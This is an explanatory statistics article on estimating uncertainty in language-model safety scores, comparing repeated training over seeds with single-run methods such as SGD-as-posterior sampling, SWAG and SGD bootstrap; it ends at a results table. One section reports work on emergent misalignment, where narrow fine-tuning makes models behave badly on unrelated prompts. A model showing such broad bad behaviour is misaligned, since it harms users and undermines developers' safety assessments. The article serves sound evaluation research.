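# Can SGD iterates from one training run replace repeated training over random seeds when estimating uncertainty in safety scores?

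## What an error bar on a safety score can refer to

A safety score summarises how often a language model produces harmful output on a test. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare training methods. Training is partly random, so a developer who repeats it with only the random numbers changed gets a slightly different model and usually a slightly different score. The direct way to measure this variation is to train several times and compare the scores, but few can afford to do that for a large model. A single training run also produces a long series of intermediate models, which under certain conditions behaves like a sample from a probability distribution. A cheaper method could therefore estimate the error bar from that series. Whether this can work depends on what the error bar has to cover.

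### Training and its by-products

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts in order to lower a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the algorithm draws a minibatch, which is a small random group of training examples, and computes the gradient of the loss on that group: the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

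wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · gₜ

Here wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, gₜ for the minibatch gradient and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. Because a minibatch is only a sample of the data, gₜ is a noisy estimate of the full gradient, and the weights keep fluctuating even after the loss has stopped falling. Language-model developers mostly use variants of SGD such as AdamW, which rescales each step using a running record of past gradients. The same terms apply to these variants, but theorems about plain SGD may not hold for them.

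An iterate is the model's weights after any one update. A checkpoint is an iterate that somebody has saved and can therefore test. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. The recipe is everything else the developer settles before training: the data, architecture, optimiser and schedule. A run is one execution of a recipe with one seed.

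In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (trained further) two open models on sets of 14,624 instruction-response pairs, using minibatches of 64, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a version of AdamW. One pass through such a set takes about 229 updates, so a run of five passes has a little over 1,100 iterates. They saved five iterates per run, one per pass, and repeated each recipe with five seeds. Frontier developers also keep checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same weights, mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and reports results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise.

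### What the tests report

A refusal benchmark is a list of harmful requests that a model should refuse. SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from hate speech to unqualified medical advice. A second language model judges whether each reply gives substantial help with the request. The score is the percentage of requests that the tested model fulfils, so a higher score is worse.

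In red teaming, testers attack the model with prompts designed to get round its refusals, and the usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that elicit the prohibited behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is defined only once the tester specifies what counts as success, which distribution of harmful goals the attacks come from, and what resources the attacker has. Two attack success rates with different specifications estimate different quantities, and adding error bars does not make them comparable.

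An error bar also doesn't correct for a judge that errs in one direction. The SORRY-Bench judge's agreement with human annotators was 81% on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement. If the judge's mistakes tend to be lenient, every run and checkpoint will look safer than it is, and this bias won't show up in the spread of scores.

### Three questions for one number

Suppose a model fulfils 78% of the 440 SORRY-Bench requests. A reader may want to know how this model behaves on these requests, how it behaves on similar ones, or how models trained the same way behave.

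*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates the two questions about a single model. It summarizes the method that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) present in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It calls performance on the questions in the test "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

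Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, already distinguished a model, meaning one particular setting of the weights, from a learning approach, meaning the whole set-up that produces models. They trained 100,000 small text-labelling networks for each of seven tasks, changing only the seed, and divided them at random between two identical "approaches". They then compared pairs of networks, one from each side, using a standard significance test at the 5% level. Depending on the task, between 10.7% and 34.5% of the pairs differed significantly. The test was sound because the two networks in such a pair really did differ, but it would be wrong to conclude that one approach was better. Picking the best of 50 networks on separate development data before each comparison lowered the range only a little, to between 9.4% and 29.1%.

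A simple model of the score shows where each kind of variation belongs. Let p(w, x) be the probability that a model with weights w answers prompt x harmfully, and let f(w) be the average of p(w, x) over the whole population of similar prompts. For one checkpoint of one run, tested on n prompts, the observed score S is

S = μ + R + C + I + D

- μ is the recipe mean, the average of f(w) over seeds and over the late part of training.
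- R is the run effect, the distance between μ and the average of f(w) over this run's late checkpoints.
- C is the checkpoint effect, the distance between this checkpoint's f(w) and the average for its own run.
- I is the item-sampling error, which arises because the test uses n prompts and not the whole population.
- D is decoding noise: a model that samples its words at random may refuse a request on one attempt and fulfil it on the next.

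This assumes that the tested checkpoint is typical of those late in training. The assumption is less plausible when the learning rate falls towards zero at the end of training, because the final weights then differ systematically from slightly earlier ones.

The variances of these terms add up, by the law of total variance. For any score Y and any other random quantity Z,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Z)] + Var(E[Y | Z])

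In words, the total variance is the average variance at a fixed Z, plus the variance of the averages as Z changes. *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this law with the trained weights as Z. The first term is then evaluation noise for a fixed trained model, and the second is variation across training runs. Its experiments used small regression networks and redrew the training data for every run, so the second term includes variation from the data as well as the seed. Applying the law again within each term separates R from C and I from D.

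| Question | What stays fixed | What the error bar must cover |
|---|---|---|
| How does this model behave on these prompts? | Weights and prompts | D |
| How does it behave on similar prompts? | Weights | I and D |
| How do models made by this recipe behave? | The recipe | R, C, I and D |

Seed spread, the standard deviation of the final score over runs that differ only in seed, is therefore relevant only to the recipe. Once the weights are fixed, R and C are constants, and μ + R + C equals f(w), the quantity that a tester of the released model is trying to estimate. A wider interval that allowed for other seeds would describe models that nobody will deploy.

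The clearest case for leaving seeds out of the error bar is a safety team's decision about whether to release one fixed set of weights. The team needs to know how those weights will respond to users, whose prompts will be similar to the tested ones but rarely identical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the narrower question of how a model does on the tested prompts alone when that specific list is what matters, as in a driving-theory test with published questions. The error bar for that question is zero when decoding at temperature zero, which in principle always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

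Comparing two training methods, such as two ways of making a model refuse, means comparing their average scores across seeds. With m runs of each method, the uncertainty in each average is roughly the standard deviation of scores across seeds divided by √m. With only one run of each, there is no way to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the method or the seed. Predicting a model's score after retraining is harder than estimating the average, because the developer will get a single new run, which can vary by the full spread across seeds however well the average is known.

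Under the same model, checkpoint spread (the standard deviation of a score over late checkpoints of one run) includes C and some decoding noise. It cannot include R directly, because R is the same at every checkpoint of the run and cancels out of differences between checkpoints. Seed spread includes both C and R. A single run can replace many only if there is some reason to think that the movement of the weights within it resembles the differences between runs.

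Item-sampling error is largely missing from both spreads, since testers normally give every run and every checkpoint the same prompts. Wang makes this point about training curves, which plot score against training step. If training has converged and the answers are deterministic, the curve is flat, but a different set of questions would still give a different score. Wang uses different terms from those here, and counts training seeds, training steps and random decoding as sources of "prediction noise".

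### The size of the item-sampling error

The part of the error bar that comes from the prompts is cheap to estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen larger population. For scores of 0 or 1, the standard error of the average score s over n independent questions is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

Fraser and colleagues saw harmfulness rates from 73% to 82% across five seeds in their most variable case. For a rate of 78%, near the middle of that range, and 440 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 440) = 0.0198, or about 2.0 percentage points. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from roughly 74% to 82%. At a rate of 5%, which is 22 harmful answers, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 440) = 0.0104, or about 1.0 point, which is smaller in absolute terms but about a fifth of the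 rate itself.

When the model gives one randomly decoded answer per prompt, this formula covers both decoding noise and item-sampling error. Miller uses the law of total variance to separate the two, and shows that averaging K answers to each prompt divides the decoding part of the variance by K but doesn't change the item-sampling part. For example, if prompt difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third, and adding more answers can cut it by at most two thirds.

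The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. SORRY-Bench has ten per category, and a model that fulfils one request for fraud advice may well fulfil the other nine. If we treat the 44 categories as a sample of the harms that matter, perfect correlation within each category would make the 440 prompts only as informative as 44 independent ones, and the standard error at 78% would be 6.2 points. Real correlations are weaker, but Miller found that accounting for them tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

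The interval of 1.96 standard errors is also less reliable on small tests, because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true rates and measured coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives an error of zero when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. This is a serious defect for safety work, where the hoped-for result is zero harmful answers.

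Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions that stays sensible near 0% and 100%, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 22 harmful answers out of 440, the Wilson interval runs from 3.3% to 7.5%, and the bell-curve interval from 3.0% to 7.0%. For no harmful answers out of 440, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 0.9%. With 440 answers, the choice of formula matters little unless the rate is close to zero, but it matters a great deal for a single SORRY-Bench category, whose score is based on only ten prompts.

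### Current practice

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a good example of current work, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a test of it called EMERGE, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned each of eight open models once on each of thirteen datasets (104 combinations), using a single seed, and ranked the models by how far their behaviour worsened on average.

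Domingues and colleagues computed error bars by resampling the test items 300 times and recalculating the scores each time, without retraining. The resulting intervals are narrow. Gemma-3-12B scores 0.220, with an interval from 0.213 to 0.225, which overlaps that of Gemma-3-4B, so the two count as tied. No other neighbours in the ranking have overlapping intervals. Domingues and colleagues note that the intervals reflect the evaluation items but omit variation across fine-tuning runs, and they describe the separations as "lower bounds on the total uncertainty". Running more seeds for all 104 combinations would have needed substantially more computing.

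A ranking of models by their susceptibility to fine-tuning is a claim about training recipes, so the missing run-to-run variance matters, especially where the gap between models is small. Each model's score averages thirteen fine-tunes, which reduces the effect of run-to-run variation if the runs are independent. On that assumption, a seed spread of about 0.02 in the score of a single fine-tune would make the gap between Qwen3-8B (0.236) and Gemma-3-12B (0.220) statistically indistinguishable from zero, even with no item-sampling error. The gap between Ministral-3-14B (0.565) and Llama-3.3-70B (0.306) would still be distinguishable from zero at any seed spread below about 0.34.

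For most models, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned a benign control on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same seed. They argue that differences between a model and its control therefore cannot come from training randomness. That follows only if a given seed shifts both by the same amount, but their weights diverge from the first update onward because the answers differ.

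## SGD iterates as approximate posterior draws

One way to treat the iterates of a single run as a sample is to view them as draws from the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data and a prior. The prior is a distribution that describes which weights were plausible before anyone saw the data. If late iterates behaved like draws from the posterior, a developer could score several of them and use the standard deviation of the scores as an error bar.

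Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when the iterates of SGD with a constant learning rate approximate posterior draws. Such a run first descends towards a minimum of the loss, then keeps moving around it because the minibatch noise persists. Eventually the weights reach a stationary distribution, meaning that the probability of finding them in any given region stops changing.

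### The derivation

Let L(w) be the average loss over N training examples. If the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, plus a small share for the prior, then the posterior is proportional to exp(−N·L(w)), and weights with a lower loss are more probable. From here on, ε is the learning rate (η in the previous section) and S is the number of examples in a minibatch, no longer the observed score. Mandt and colleagues make four assumptions about the late part of training:

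1. Gaussian noise. A minibatch gradient is an average over S examples, so the central limit theorem makes its error roughly Gaussian.
2. Constant noise. The covariance matrix of a single example's gradient is the same everywhere in the region where the late iterates move. It is written BBᵀ, the product of a matrix B and its transpose, and the minibatch gradient has covariance BBᵀ/S.
3. Small steps. A continuous path is a good approximation to the sequence of separate updates.
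4. Quadratic loss. Near the minimum, L(w) = ½wᵀAw, with w measured from the minimum. A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. All the curvatures are positive.

Under these assumptions SGD becomes an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which physicists use to model a particle on a spring that random collisions keep in motion:

dw = −εAw dt + (ε/√S) B dW

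Time t is the number of updates, and dW is a Gaussian increment, independent over time. The spring term pulls the weights back towards the minimum, more strongly the further away they are, while the noise term scatters them.

In the long run the weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum, with a covariance matrix Σ. At each update the pull shrinks this covariance by about ε(ΣA + AΣ), and the noise adds (ε²/S)BBᵀ. The covariance stops changing when the two are equal. Dividing by ε gives

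ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S) BBᵀ

Along a single direction with curvature a and per-example gradient variance b², this reduces to a variance of εb²/(2Sa). The iterates spread further when the learning rate ε is higher, the minibatch size S is smaller or the minimum is flatter.

Under the quadratic assumption, the posterior is also Gaussian, with the same centre and covariance A⁻¹/N, or 1/(Na) in one direction. This covariance depends on the amount of data but not on ε or S, which the developer chooses for other reasons. Nothing in ordinary training makes the two covariances agree, so somebody has to tune the settings until they do.

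Mandt and colleagues expect the assumptions to fail early in training and to become reasonable near a deep minimum. They tested the assumptions on linear and logistic regressions with at most 11 input features, and the iterates' covariance closely matched the prediction. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues found in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) that the assumptions do not hold for deep networks.

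### A one-parameter example

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its task is to estimate the mean of N = 10,000 measurements whose variance is 1. With a loss of ½(x − w)² for each measurement x, the curvature is 1. The gradient for one measurement is w − x, which also has variance 1. For minibatches of S = 10 and a learning rate of 0.02, the variance of the iterates is

0.02 × 1 / (2 × 10 × 1) = 0.001

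If the prior is flat enough to ignore, the posterior variance is 1/10,000 = 0.0001. The standard deviation is 0.032 for the iterates and 0.010 for the posterior, so treating the raw iterates as posterior draws would give an error bar about three times too wide.

The two variances match when ε/(2S) = 1/N. This requires a learning rate of 2S/N = 0.002, a tenth of the original. For a model with d weights, Mandt and colleagues derive the best single learning rate as

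ε* = (2S/N) × d / Tr(BBᵀ)

where Tr(BBᵀ) is the gradient variance summed over all the weights. "Best" here means minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that equals zero when they coincide. Momentum, by which each update carries over part of the last one, changes the answer again. If an optimiser keeps 90% of the previous step, the variance of the iterates is ten times as large at the same learning rate.

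The small-steps assumption turns out to be dispensable. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the discrete updates exactly for a quadratic loss. In the notation used here, their result is

ΣA + AΣ − εAΣA = (ε/S) BBᵀ

The formula also holds for noise that isn't Gaussian. In one direction it gives a variance of εb²/(Sa(2 − εa)), which is 0.00101 in the example, 1% more than the continuous-time value. The gap widens as εa, the learning rate times the curvature, increases. At εa = 1 the true variance is double the continuous-time value, and it grows without limit as εa approaches 2. Liu and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs in one dimension and found that their formula matched the results over the whole stable range, while the continuous approximation was acceptable only below εa = 1.

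In Mandt and colleagues' equation, the learning rate ε and minibatch size S appear only as the ratio ε/S, so doubling both should leave the spread unchanged. This scaling also breaks down at large learning rates and small minibatches, and Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*.

### The shape of the distribution

With more than one weight, a single learning rate usually can't match the posterior in every direction. If the model can represent the true data distribution and N is large, the gradient-noise covariance BBᵀ equals the Hessian A. SGD's stationary variance is then ε/(2S) in every direction, however steep the loss is, whereas the posterior is narrower in steeper directions, where the data constrain the weights more.

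With N = 10,000 and S = 10 as before, two weights with curvatures 1 and 0.01 have posterior variances of 0.0001 and 0.01. The best single learning rate, about 0.004, gives both weights an iterate variance of about 0.0002. This is twice the posterior variance for the first weight and a fiftieth of it for the second.

Mandt and colleagues address this by replacing the learning rate with a preconditioner, the matrix (2S/N)(BBᵀ)⁻¹, which adjusts the step size in each direction. Under their assumptions, the iterates then have exactly the posterior covariance. The preconditioner cut the KL divergence between iterates and posterior from 18.7 to 0.7 on a wine-rating regression with 4,898 examples, and from about 1,001 to 1.8 on a protein dataset with 45,730 examples.

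For a language model, this matrix would have one row and one column per weight, making it too large to store. A diagonal version, with one step size per weight, is feasible, and AdamW already rescales each weight separately. However, AdamW divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, while the best diagonal preconditioner divides by the variance itself. Ordinary AdamW training therefore doesn't correct the shape.

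### How many independent draws a run contains

Successive iterates are nearly identical because one update moves the weights only slightly. In the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with learning rate ε, the correlation between iterates k updates apart is e^(−εak) along a direction with curvature a. In the one-parameter example, this correlation falls to 0.37 after 50 updates when the learning rate is 0.02 and after 500 updates when it is 0.002.

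Dividing the length of a correlated series by its integrated autocorrelation time gives the equivalent number of independent draws. This time is the sum of the correlations at all lags, positive and negative, and is about 2/(εa) updates here. One pass through the data takes N/S = 1,000 updates.

| One-parameter example | Learning rate 0.02 | Learning rate 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the iterates | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
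| Posterior variance | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Updates per independent draw | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Independent draws per pass | about 10 | about 1 |
| Variance of the average over one pass | 0.000095 | 0.000057 |

The extra draws at the higher rate don't locate the minimum any more precisely. The average of ten draws with variance 0.001 has variance 0.0001, the same as a single draw at the matched rate.

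Mandt and colleagues also arrive at one draw per pass, but for a different sampler, which averages all the iterates from one pass and treats the average as a single posterior draw. They argue that this sampler is optimal and that, under their assumptions, no method that accesses the data only through noisy gradients can produce independent posterior draws faster.

However, the averages are only approximate posterior draws. In the example, their variance is 95% of the posterior variance at a learning rate of 0.02 but only 57% at 0.002, so averaging works better at the rate that makes the raw iterates too wide. Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, call the one-draw-per-pass conclusion erroneous because the terms it neglects are not small over a single pass. In their simulation, the covariance of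 averages over one pass did not match the simple formula, while that of averages over eight passes came close. Mandt and colleagues had already noted that the learning rate must be high enough for the averaging to work and low enough for the four assumptions to hold.

SGD needs more passes per independent draw along flat directions. In the two-weight example, the flat weight needs about 50. Negrea and colleagues measured a slower case in a logistic regression on one million airline flights, with only three explanatory variables. Plain SGD took about 150 passes per independent draw, and SGD with a suitable preconditioner took 1.2.

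At one draw per pass, the five-pass fine-tunes of Fraser and colleagues would contain about five independent draws, even if the weights had been in their stationary distribution from the start. A run that sees each example once would contain one. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't add independent draws. A short window also makes the measured spread too small, because iterates from the same stretch of training lie close to one another. In the example at the matched rate, the variance among all the iterates of a single pass averages only 43% of the full stationary variance.

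### Samplers for larger models

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, adds artificial Gaussian noise to SGD:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (h/2)·N·gₜ + √h·zₜ

Here gₜ is again the minibatch gradient, zₜ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1, and h is a step size. The artificial noise adds variance h to each update, and the minibatch noise adds variance proportional to h². As h shrinks, the artificial noise dominates and the stationary distribution approaches the posterior. Unlike tuning plain SGD, this method doesn't require the user to know BBᵀ.

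With a fixed step size the draws remain too spread out, as Mandt and colleagues show. In the one-parameter example, if h is chosen so that the gradient step equals 0.002, the minibatch noise alone produces the posterior variance, and the artificial noise doubles it. Making the step ten times smaller reduces the excess to 10%, but each independent draw then takes about ten passes. Exact results require steps that shrink towards zero, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, a condition given in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026). The draws become more correlated as the steps shrink. A developer would also have to plan the run for sampling in advance, since the method can't work on existing checkpoints.

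SWAG (stochastic weight averaging, Gaussian) is closer to ordinary training. Maddox and colleagues start from a trained network and continue SGD at a high constant learning rate, typically recording the weights once per pass. They keep a running mean of the weights, a running mean of their squares, and the last K deviations from the mean. The squares give a variance for each weight separately, Σ_diag, and the deviations give a rough picture of how weights vary together, Σ_low-rank. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on the mean weights, with covariance

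½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank)

The factor of one half is needed because both terms already include the variance of each weight. Sets of weights drawn from this Gaussian are independent of one another, unlike the iterates. But they can't contain more information than the iterates used to fit it, and an error in the fitted width affects every draw. Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most directions, because the iterates vary along only a few of the network's many dimensions.

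The evaluation of SWAG averaged the predictions of 30 sampled networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, one SWAG run had a negative log-likelihood of 0.660 (lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it most). Averaging three separately trained networks gave 0.692, and averaging five gave 0.648, so one run did about as well as several by this measure. However, this comparison measures the quality of averaged predictions, and two groups of networks can be equally good on that measure even if scores vary much more from network to network in one group than in the other.

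SWAG stores K + 2 vectors, each as long as the model's full list of weights, which is impractical for a large language model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this storage because it freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Onal, Flöge and colleagues, 2024) applied SWAG to these matrices in LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. On the harder set of ARC, a collection of school science questions, ordinary fine-tuning reached 57.8% accuracy, the averaged weights 63.5% and SWAG's sampled weights 62.3%. Sampling made the model's predicted probabilities more reliable, but the gain in accuracy came from averaging the weights. An ensemble of five SWAG runs reached 66.5%.

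The SWAG distribution is centred on averaged weights, which here scored more than four points higher in accuracy than the model from ordinary fine-tuning, with standard errors of about half a point over three runs. If a developer releases the ordinary final checkpoint, an interval built from SWAG draws may therefore be centred on the wrong score.

Later work has reduced the number of parameters the method needs. *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (2025) reports 9.4 million parameters for SWAG on LoRA matrices with K = 10, against 0.8 million for plain LoRA of the same rank. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) freeze the outer LoRA matrices as well and train only a small square matrix between them. They found that a covariance of rank 2, meaning two directions of joint variation, was often enough. That finding applies to the space of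 this small matrix, and they aimed to make predictions reliable, not to estimate how much scores vary between runs.

Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, come closest to replacing repeated runs. They used SWAG draws from a single LoRA run to approximate the scores that many separately fine-tuned vision-language models would give to particular examples. The average scores agreed strongly with those of the separately trained models, but agreement on the variances depended on a scale factor that multiplies the SWAG covariance. This is a problem for estimating error bars, because their width depends on the variance, and checking the scale factor requires the extra runs that the method was meant to avoid.

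### From weights to a score

An error bar on a safety score needs the variance of f(w), the harmfulness rate over all similar prompts. The delta method obtains it from the covariance of the weights. If f is smooth and the weights stay close to the minimum w*, then f is nearly a straight line over the relevant range:

f(w) ≈ f(w*) + ∇fᵀ(w − w*)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the score, which records how fast the score changes with each weight. The variance of a linear function then follows directly:

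Var f(w) ≈ ∇fᵀ Σ ∇f

Testers don't need to compute ∇f, because they can score the saved checkpoints and take the standard deviation of the scores. The formula is useful for understanding what that standard deviation measures.

In the one-parameter example, suppose that moving w by 0.01 changes the harmfulness rate by half a percentage point, a slope of 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.02, the standard deviation of the harmfulness rate is 0.5 × 0.032, or 1.6 percentage points. At the matched learning rate of 0.002, it is 0.5 points. The data and the minimum are the same in both cases, so the higher learning rate alone roughly triples the error bar.

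With two weights, whether the error bar is too wide or too narrow depends on the score. At the best single learning rate, the error bar would be 1.4 times as wide as the posterior's for a score that responds only to the steep weight, and about a seventh as wide for a score that responds only to the flat weight. Two safety benchmarks applied to the same checkpoints could therefore have error bars that are wrong in opposite directions, and the tester would not be able to tell. The approximation also fails where ∇f is close to zero or the score changes abruptly.

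### The posterior and repeated training

Even if all these problems were solved and the iterates were perfect posterior draws, they would still only describe which weights fit the data, given the prior. To learn how much the score would change with another seed, a developer needs a different distribution, that of the weights the training procedure produces when it is repeated.

In the one-parameter example, the seed spread in w differs from the posterior standard deviation, which is 0.010. If the learning rate falls slowly to zero, every seed gives the mean of the 10,000 measurements, so the seed spread is zero. If the learning rate stays at 0.02, the final weights of separate runs have a standard deviation of 0.032, as do the late iterates within one run. With a hundred times as much data, the posterior standard deviation would fall to 0.001, but the seed spread at this learning rate would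 still be 0.032.

In the constant-rate case, a single run can replace many because the loss has only one minimum, so every run ends up moving around the same point with the same noise. This holds whether or not the iterates match the posterior. Lowering the learning rate to 0.002 to match the posterior would spoil the estimate, since the spread of the iterates would then be only a third of the spread across seeds under the original recipe.

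When the loss has several minima, the posterior and the distribution over repeated runs can also weight them differently. For example, two basins might hold 90% and 10% of the posterior probability and have harmfulness rates of 2% and 10%. Under the posterior, the mean rate is 2.8% and the standard deviation is 2.4 percentage points. If training ends in each basin half the time, repeated runs have a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 4 points. A better posterior sampler would not remove this difference, because SGD doesn't reach basins in proportion to their posterior probability.

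The posterior does capture uncertainty that seeds leave out, which arises because the training set is finite and another sample would have favoured somewhat different weights. But it captures this reliably only if the model can represent the true distribution of the data. Otherwise, as Negrea and colleagues point out, posterior intervals don't have their nominal coverage over repeated datasets, however large the sample, and the iterates need a different scaling to reproduce the variation from refitting on new data.

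## SGD iterates as bootstrap draws

The bootstrap estimates how much a fitted model would change with different training data. An analyst with N examples draws N of them at random with replacement and refits the model to this resampled set. After a few hundred refits, the spread of the fitted parameters approximates their spread over fresh datasets. The method needs no prior, but hundreds of refits are infeasible for a large model. Statisticians have therefore looked for ways to recover the same spread from the iterates of SGD.

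### The sampling distribution

Suppose the training examples are independent draws from a population, and let w* be the weights that minimise the average loss over that population. Training can only minimise the average loss over the N examples, which gives slightly different weights ŵ. If the loss is smooth and has a single minimum, ŵ follows an approximately Gaussian distribution around w* when N is large, with covariance

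H⁻¹GH⁻¹ / N

H is the Hessian at the minimum (A in the previous section), and G is the covariance matrix of a single example's gradient there (previously BBᵀ). The more the gradient varies between examples, the more the average gradient changes when the sample changes. H⁻¹ converts that change into the distance the minimum moves, which is shorter where the loss curves more sharply. For a single direction with curvature a and gradient variance b², the formula gives a variance of b²/(Na²).

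The posterior variance in the same direction is 1/(Na). The two variances are equal when b² = a, which happens if the model can represent the true distribution of the data. In the one-parameter example, both variances are 1/10,000. If the measurements had a variance of 4 but the loss stayed at ½(x − w)², the curvature would still be 1, so the posterior variance would not change. But the mean of 10,000 measurements would have a variance of 0.0004 across datasets, so a posterior error bar would be half as wide as it should be. A language model can't represent the distribution of its training text exactly, so H⁻¹GH⁻¹/N is the better guide to the effect of new data.

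### Draws from a single run

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical inference using SGD*, estimate this covariance from one run with a fixed learning rate, without computing either matrix. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Discard an initial burn-in period, so that the remaining iterates all come from the neighbourhood of the minimum.
2. Average the next t iterates.
3. Discard the d iterates after those, so that successive averages are nearly independent.
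4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough averages (200 in the main simulations), and take their overall mean as ŵ.
5. Multiply each average's deviation from ŵ by √(K·t/N). For linear regression with minibatches of S examples, K = S.

The analyst then treats the rescaled averages as bootstrap refits, for example by using their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles as the endpoints of a 95% interval.

The purpose of averaging is to remove the learning rate ε from the answer. In one direction, the iterates have variance εb²/(2Sa), and each independent draw takes about 2/(εa) updates. The average of t iterates therefore has variance

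εb²/(2Sa) × 2/(εa) / t = b²/(Sa²t)

and ε cancels. Rescaling multiplies this by S·t/N, which leaves b²/(Na²), the variance over new datasets.

The same factor works in every direction, whereas no single factor would work for the raw iterates. In the earlier example of two weights with curvatures 1 and 0.01, the raw variance at a learning rate of 0.02 would have to shrink tenfold for the first weight and grow tenfold for the second.

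If a segment lasts exactly one pass through the data, S·t equals N and the rescaling factor is 1. The draw is then the plain average of the iterates over that pass, which Mandt and colleagues treat as a posterior draw.

Short segments give a variance that is too small. Under the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, the share of the target variance that a segment recovers is

1 − (1 − e^(−εat)) / (εat)

In the one-parameter example at a learning rate of 0.02, this gives 95% of the variance for one-pass segments, as found earlier, but only 57% for segments of 100 iterates. For a weight with curvature 0.01, a one-pass segment recovers only 9% of the variance, so an error bar for a score that depends only on that weight would be less than a third of the correct width. Recovering 95% would take segments of 100 passes.

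### Conditions and coverage

The main theorem of Li and colleagues applies to differentiable convex losses, which have no separate valleys. It also requires the following:

- The gradient always pulls the weights back towards a single minimum, at least in proportion to their distance from it: (w − ŵ)ᵀ∇L(w) ≥ α‖w − ŵ‖² for some α > 0.
- The gradient grows at most in proportion to that distance, and differs from H(w − ŵ) by at most a multiple of the squared distance.
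- The loss has positive curvature in every direction at the minimum.
- The minibatch gradient is correct on average, has bounded second and fourth moments, and has a covariance that changes only gradually near the minimum.

A loss with a second minimum violates the condition on the pull, because its gradient is zero at a point other than ŵ. Even logistic regression violates it, because the slope of its loss levels off far from the minimum. Li and colleagues prove a version of the result for logistic regression by changing the loss and how SGD samples its gradients, although ordinary SGD also did well in their simulations.

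Under these conditions, the error in the estimated covariance, before rescaling, is at most a constant times √ε + √(1/(tε) + tε²). This bound goes to zero only if the learning rate falls as the segments get longer, but not too fast. A rate proportional to t^(−2/3) works. Li and colleagues found that a large constant rate was just as accurate in practice, and they suspect that the restriction comes from their method of proof.

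They compared their intervals with the ordinary bootstrap in simulated regressions with ten parameters, using 100 examples for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. These are the results for nominal 95% intervals and segments of 500 iterates:

| Method | Linear: coverage | Linear: length | Logistic: coverage | Logistic: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 95.5% | 4.51 | 93.7% | 0.249 |
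| SGD, learning rate 0.02 | 92.3% | 3.77 | 87.1% | 0.196 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.004 | 86.2% | 3.20 | 59.6% | 0.111 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 94.1% | 4.14 | 93.2% | about 0.25 |

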